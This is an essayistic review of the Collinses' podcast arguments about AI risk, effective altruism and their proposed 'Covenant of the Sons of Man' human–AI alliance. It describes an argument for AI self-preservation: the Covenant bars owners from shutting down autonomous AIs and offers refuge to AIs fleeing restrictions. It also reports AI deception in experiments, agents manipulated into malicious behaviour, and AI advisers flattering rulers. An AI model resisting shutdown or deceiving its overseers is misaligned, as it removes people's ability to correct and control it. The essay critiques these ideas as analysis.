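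Malcolm sees this as the morality of people who instinctively identify with prey. He says his own sympathies go to the lion, and adds that this leaves him with just as many blind spots. His more serious objection is to treating suffering as the foundation of ethics. Evolution gave us pleasure and pain because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, so he argues that a person who builds a morality on them is like a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues only the making of paperclips, without considering whether anything else matters.

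But evolution explains the wish for descendants at least as easily as it explains the dislike of pain, and the Collinses base much of their position on that wish. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whose earlier work helped to inspire EA, used this kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that it is easy to explain by natural selection why we favour our relatives, and much harder to explain why anyone would care equally about strangers. If either attitude is mere programming, it is the favouritism. In any case, a person can side with the lion and still want to avoid human extinction.

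The hosts argue that a culture whose members have few children will disappear. Simone says that people who see the world through impractical lenses "just die out". She also says that MacAskill is famously pronatalist and argues for having children in *What We Owe the Future*. When Elon Musk claimed that childless people lack a stake in the future, Askell replied that she has a strong one because she cares about people thriving whether or not they are related to her. Malcolm says he would have given much the same answer before he had children, but now believes he was wrong.

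It isn't clear why any of this should count against a view about AI. Movements also grow by persuading adults, which is how the rationalists got most of their members. Malcolm relies on persuasion himself when he urges listeners not to attack EAs because a single change of mind may bring them over. Birth rates also take generations to have an effect, while the quarrel over AI is about the next few years or decades.

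The complaint about insularity has more merit. Simone remembers a dinner party in New York where the leader of a community of women in AI had never heard of alignment, and the alignment people there had never heard of her. Some effective altruists also complain of orthodox beliefs and barriers to deep criticism in their own movement. But Simone reports that Claude's team has been the most responsive to people she knows who work on AI ethics, and the community can't be completely closed, since it put the Collinses on stage at Manifest.

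The AI safety community doesn't have one view of AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of a company that aims to automate work, say they would like to answer the critics who accuse them of destroying the world, but can find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They settle on Yudkowsky as its central figure. The hosts do the same, which makes their charge that the community has an outdated picture of AI look stronger than it is. Yudkowsky worked out his main ideas long before ChatGPT, and Malcolm thinks he should have dropped the orthogonality thesis once every leading model turned out to be a predictor of human text. But Soares's point that developers grow AIs rather than craft them describes how companies train language models today. And many of the researchers who worry about deception do so because they have watched language models deceive, in the same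 experiments that Malcolm reads aloud.

Malcolm also suspects that EAs rarely talk to AIs except to test them. His main example is Askell, which is odd because her job is to shape a chatbot's character.

Malcolm's most specific complaint is that EAs raise questions without trying to answer them. His example is an article in which MacAskill asked why a wife should take her husband's name. Malcolm would have compared societies with different customs to see which did better, and he realises during the episode that MacAskill meant the question ethically while he hears it practically. The two do differ in temperament, but the complaint is an odd one to make about a movement known for calculating how much good each charity does per dollar. Malcolm's comparison also wouldn't settle much, because societies with different customs for married names differ in many other ways.

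### Hard EA

The hosts' alternative is Hard EA, which Simone contrasts with doing good as a form of moral signalling. Its foundation looks for projects that can eventually pay for themselves and do some good along the way. When Malcolm Collins described it in the episode on lying, it had already put money into genetics and was preparing its first AI project, a video game in which one AI directs the story and others play the characters. He thought a year's work by a team in Brazil would cost about $100,000. Players would in effect be running poorly controlled experiments on how AIs behave. He also proposed keeping donors' DNA sequences on file, in case people in the distant future wanted to recreate something of the donors.

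Requiring projects to earn money is a sensible defence against waste, but it excludes much of what charity is for. The families most at risk from malaria can't pay much for bed nets. A safety test that every AI company can use for free may benefit the world greatly without earning an investor anything.

By their own account, the Collinses also applied for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports much AI safety work, and were turned down. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who is the fund's main backer, had given their pronatalist foundation nearly half a million dollars in 2022, so his circle had not refused them all support. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the fund's selection process, calls it "risk averse" and opinionated about the grants it allows. Such a fund will reject many unusual applicants even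 when it has no objection to their ideas about AI.

### Is opposition to AI the new "woke"?

In August 2026 Collins and Collins turned to other opponents, people who hate AI because of what it is already doing. They call this movement "Woke 3.0" and expect it to bring apologies, cancellations and death threats. Their main example is Hank Green, a popular maker of educational videos, who cut back his output and apologised at length after fans learned he had used ChatGPT to research a script. Simone thinks people who refuse such tools are choosing to join a permanent underclass.

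Malcolm says that left-wing posts against AI now far outnumber posts about race, trans issues or immigration. He bases this on an AI's analysis of the mood on X, which is weak evidence. The hostility is probably not specific to the left, either. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Katherine Dee, a writer on internet culture whom the hosts quote, expected opponents of technology to appear on both the left and the right. Malcolm says she was wrong, and wants right-wing critics of AI out of the party.

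Dee also compares the new movement to the old one, but calls the complaints behind it "perfectly legitimate". They include the use of artists' work without permission, lost jobs, surveillance, and harm to people's mental health and skills. The hosts answer some of them. Simone, for instance, says AI has taught her to repair household items she would otherwise have left broken. That is a fair reply to the worry about lost skills, and it doesn't depend on anyone having been rude to Hank Green.

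The hosts find it strange that this movement and Yudkowsky's barely overlap. The two don't organise together or turn up in each other's discussions. A person can find chatbots useful, use them every day, and still want governments to stop companies from building a superintelligence.

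## Their proposal: an alliance between humans and AI

Malcolm Collins expects weak AIs to get out of control. He thinks people will need help to stop them, and that the best help will come from other AIs. He and Simone propose a pact, the Covenant of the Sons of Man, in which humans and AIs protect each other's autonomy. They set out its terms piecemeal in the blackmail episode, between readings from Anthropic's study, and promise an official statement later.

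### What members promise

Any human or AI can join the alliance. Members ally themselves with "any intelligence that is downstream of human technology", which includes AIs and any animals that technology makes much smarter, and pledge to protect humanity's "continued autonomy". The hosts see themselves as natural partners for AIs because they screen their embryos genetically. Malcolm believes that people who want to get rid of AI also want to get rid of families like his. "We are each other's only friends," he says, and asks any AI listening to remember this when the time comes.

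A member forfeits protection if its actions would eventually take away everyone else's freedom to act. Malcolm's example is an AI that copies itself without end, even if it says it values autonomy. His general test is whether all the other members would lose their autonomy if a group achieved its goal. If so, they have to stop the group. He first says that such a group must be eradicated. Simone would only withdraw support from it, and Malcolm then settles for constraining it.

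Enforcement depends on self-interest. Malcolm expects independent AIs to watch for any AI that suddenly grows far more powerful than the rest and to act together against it, because it would threaten them as much as it threatened people. This network, which he calls a "social shield", would also look out for human researchers building dangerous systems and for antinatalists trying to wipe out humanity. He hopes many of AI's opponents would change sides once they saw it working.

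The pact limits owners as well. Malcolm recalls an experiment called AI Village, in which several models worked together and nearly voted out a Claude model that seemed not to be doing its share. Under the Covenant, he says, a company may not shut down an autonomous AI it has created unless the AI is actively hurting the company's interests. If the number of AIs became unmanageable, an owner could merge the memories of several into one. The exception for AIs that hurt the company is wide enough to let most owners do as they please, since any agent that costs more than it earns meets that condition.

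The rule against endless copying is also awkward for pronatalists. A community whose couples all had seven children would grow 3.5-fold each generation, and about 275,000-fold in ten. That is much slower than software and leaves time to negotiate, but by Malcolm's test the community would still "eventually" crowd out everyone else. The Covenant needs a rule about how much land, energy and computing power each member may take, and the hosts don't offer one.

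### Why would a stronger AI keep its word?

Simone notices that Yudkowsky and Soares already accept part of the reasoning behind the pact. Their book says that a superintelligent AI would see other AIs as possible threats and try to stop them. She thinks Yudkowsky fails "to take it all the way", meaning that the threatened AIs could form an alliance that includes people.

But fear of a rival is a reason to ally with whoever can help against it, and people may not be much help. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria each worried about the others growing too strong, and they kept the balance of power by dividing up Poland. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky similarly expected superintelligences to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, partly because people couldn't read a superintelligence's code well enough to know whether it would keep a deal.

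A better argument for the pact than the hosts' is that the strongest AI this year will probably be weak by next year's standards, so it has a reason to want a rule that the strong don't destroy the weak. If it broke the rule, every other AI would also learn that it couldn't be trusted. This argument could hold as long as each AI expects newer ones to overtake it, but an AI that expected to remain the strongest wouldn't have the same reason to want the rule. The other AIs could also protect themselves just as well with a rule that covered only AIs.

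People have something to bargain with now, since they run the power stations, chip factories and courts. They can also switch AIs off, but under the Covenant they would give up much of that power at the start, in return for a promise they will later depend on the AIs to keep.

Malcolm makes the best case against his own enforcement plan in another episode, *Does AI Make Communism Feasible?*, which discusses why societies without a central authority collapse. He recalls a debate in which Stefan Molyneux, a podcaster who wants to abolish the state, assured him that everyone would rise up against anyone who started to accumulate power. "We know that doesn't happen," Malcolm says, because people who ignore the rules are good at gathering support and resources before anybody stops them. The Covenant relies on AIs to do what he says people fail to do. AIs might be better at it if they could detect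 a cheat early and act together within minutes, but he doesn't explain why they would be better.

It is also unclear how anyone would know which members were sincere. Making a pledge requires no sacrifice from an AI, so one that planned to break it would make it too. Even a sincere ally could be manipulated into breaking it. In a report on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that such agents run on plain-English commands and that people can coax them into malicious behaviour. So the pact can't replace alignment, because it only works if most of its AI members are already trustworthy.

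### A religion for machines

In "Is Religion the Answer to AI Alignment?", from February 2026, the hosts argue that an AI needs a moral and metaphysical system, meaning an account of what is right and of what exists, to keep a stable identity. Their worry about stability is reasonable, because an agent that runs for months will meet many people who want it to be something else. The episode reflects their broader view that the arguments and texts an AI learns from will align it better than rules its makers impose.

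The Collinses offer a religion, Techno-Puritanism, whose scripture is the Bible and *The Martyrdom of Man*, a history of the world that William Winwood Reade published in 1872. In 2024 the couple called it "technically atheist", but by 2025 they were describing God as a real entity that exists at a different point in time. In *The Technology Behind the Soul (Mysticism, Tech, & Witches)*, they explain that they are materialist monists, meaning they think that only the physical world exists and that what God does in it is very advanced technology. Malcolm expects the deepest laws of reality to be mathematical. A religion like this can include machines because it doesn't require a mind to have an immaterial soul.

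It is also hostile to mysticism. Malcolm objects that when two mystics disagree, neither can prove the other wrong, so the more popular one wins. He wants people to learn about reality by probing it, and to judge a state of mind by how well it predicts what happens.

By that standard, some of the evidence in the February episode is poor. The episode draws on Moltbook, where some agents appeared to have founded a religion. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Fortune (2026) that the posts were probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on subjects chosen by a human. The agents also learned from Reddit and similar forums, so one would expect them to write what people post there, including talk about religion. We can't tell from any of this whether a religion makes an AI's behavior more stable.

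Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and looked at what carried over to unfamiliar situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits.

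This result favors the hosts' approach, because training on reasons and stories generalized where training on examples did not. But the texts were about ethics, and the researchers didn't test whether metaphysics would add anything. The experiments also don't compare persuasion with imposition. Anthropic chose the texts and trained the model on them, which is as much an imposition as giving it a list of rules. A sermon on YouTube might also end up in a model's training data, but it would be among trillions of other words.

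Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since one method can generalize better than another and still not generalize far. The Covenant depends on training that generalizes very far, to AIs that could break the pact without anyone being able to punish them, and no current test comes close to that situation.

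*Epistle to the Successor*, a letter on the Effective Altruism Forum, is also written for future machines. It asks an advanced AI to spare humanity and gives reasons meant to appeal to the AI's own interests. Its author hopes the letter will end up in training data, but concedes that this is probably "quixotic". The Covenant, by contrast, offers a bargain. The Collinses also use religion as a method, which few people in AI safety are likely to have considered seriously. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 86% said they were atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

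### Relatives or replacements?

The proposal can sound like AI succession, the idea that AIs may rightly inherit the future from humans, as descendants do. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI succession and not resist it.

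The Collinses also regard AIs as family. Malcolm talks about "our AI brothers and sisters", and the pact's name makes AIs sons of man. (He also calls AI "the first truly alien intelligence", which is hard to square with calling it a brother or expecting it to behave like a person.) But one can believe that AIs descend from us without wanting them to replace us, just as most parents don't want their children to replace them while they are alive. The Covenant demands coexistence. Malcolm describes an alliance as "our only path through this", and the pledge includes humanity's lasting autonomy, so a successionist who was content for humans to die out couldn't honestly take it.

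"AI as successor" is therefore an unfair label for the pact, though it fits some of the couple's forecasts better. In the episode on communism, Simone predicts that AI and falling populations will leave much of humanity without work or property, and that governments will fail them. She expects rich people with a guilty conscience to then have AIs build and run small communities for them, which she calls "human reserves". The residents would get a house and something to do, much as an English country estate once kept footmen and underbutlers busy. She rightly thinks this is better than letting them die, but the residents would have lost control of their future, even if a small elite elsewhere had not.

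Malcolm doubts that the reserves would be pleasant. He points to a study, backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that gave people $1,000 a month for three years. By his account, the recipients ended up with less money than people who got nothing and had no more children than they did, and the researchers made the results look better than they were. He expects the same in a reserve, where officials would hide failed policies from the ruler and an AI adviser would flatter him. Malcolm would trust only an austere caste with religious dedication to rule, such as committed Techno-Puritans.

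If so, power is safe only with those who want almost nothing for themselves. He says AIs lack our drives towards pleasure, "as I wish humanity was more at times", which may be part of why he likes them. But he also says they seek independence and fight to survive, and those are the motives he warns about in a ruler.

### More children, fewer jobs

The hosts expect AI to take most jobs. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals for the arrival of superintelligence. According to Sherwood News, they include a four-day week without a pay cut, a public fund that would invest in AI companies and pay out to every citizen, and higher taxes on capital to replace the lost taxes on wages. In the notes to their episode *OpenAI Releases a "Plan" for Humans Once We Are No Longer Needed*, the hosts take the proposals as an admission that "income-based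 jobs are going to vaporize". They think that existing benefits won't work at that scale, and that OpenAI would gain from the fund because a public that depends on AI companies for its income will want them to succeed.

Automation weakens the economic case for more births, and *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why anyone should still campaign for them. It cites forecasters who expected the share of working-age Americans with a job or looking for one to fall from 63% to 58% in 2035 and 46% in the 2040s. The post suggests a reason that would still hold under full automation, which is that most lives are worth living, so each extra one makes the world better.

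Simone has a different answer. She thinks falling populations will break public services before AI is good enough to rescue them. In an earlier episode, the Collinses use Detroit and China to predict how a birth-rate collapse would affect cities and social security. But more births now wouldn't prevent this. A child born in 2027 will need support until they can start work in the mid-2040s, when those forecasters expected fewer than half of working-age Americans to be in the labour force. Malcolm also says that automation, even of physical work, is coming faster than people realise.

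The couple's cultural argument holds up better. Simone says that the future depends on who will still have "a desire and an interest in reproducing" after AI has disrupted everything, and both hosts expect it to be the very religious. People who have children for religious reasons won't stop because the economy no longer needs workers. If most other people do stop, the faithful will make up a growing share of each generation. On this view, the campaign for births is about which cultures will survive to share the world with AIs. This argument gives each group a reason to want more children of its own, but it doesn't show that the world as a whole needs more people.

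### The business behind the alliance

The couple also have a financial interest in AI agents through their product, RFAB.ai, short for Reality Fabricator. It began with interactive stories, and its sales page, *Build Autonomous AI Agents That Work 24/7*, offers agents that run continuously. The software gives a language model a personality, a list of goals and its last 50 memories, carries out any action specified in the model's answer, and then repeats the process. An agent can send emails, phone people and set itself new goals. Users get 50,000 free tokens a day and pay for heavier use.

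In the blackmail episode, Malcolm describes further plans for agents with an "inner life" that would read Reddit when they felt like it, and could find jobs and support their owners. He also wants to offer refuge on the couple's servers to any AI that fears restrictions, provided that it takes the Covenant's pledge and can pay. So far the sales page offers only "self-hosting for AI identity preservation", which presumably means that users keep an agent on their own machines. He says the couple are rushing to build autonomous models in the hope of a protective network, and he invites donations and investment.

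This business would suffer under a law against autonomous agents and benefit if the podcast's audience saw AIs as kin with a right to keep running. The notes on OpenAI's paper promote Reality Fabricator as a tool that could replace whole workforces. This doesn't make the hosts insincere. They were arguing in 2023 that advanced AIs would share human values, apparently before they had agents to sell, and the belief could equally have led to the product. But listeners should know about the business when Malcolm says that restricting AIs is dangerous.

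His attitude to safety is a bigger problem for the pact. He recalls saying in the failed application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund that he would use safety protocols only if he got the grant, because he wanted to release his work quickly.

The site also gives access to Rhodes, a chatbot that a listener built. In "We Made AI Too Based", the Collinses use it to see how far to the right an AI can go, and they repeatedly say that its answers aren't their opinions. Malcolm corrects one answer on air. He says Rhodes "doesn't even like me that much", since it told him his pronatalism didn't go far enough.
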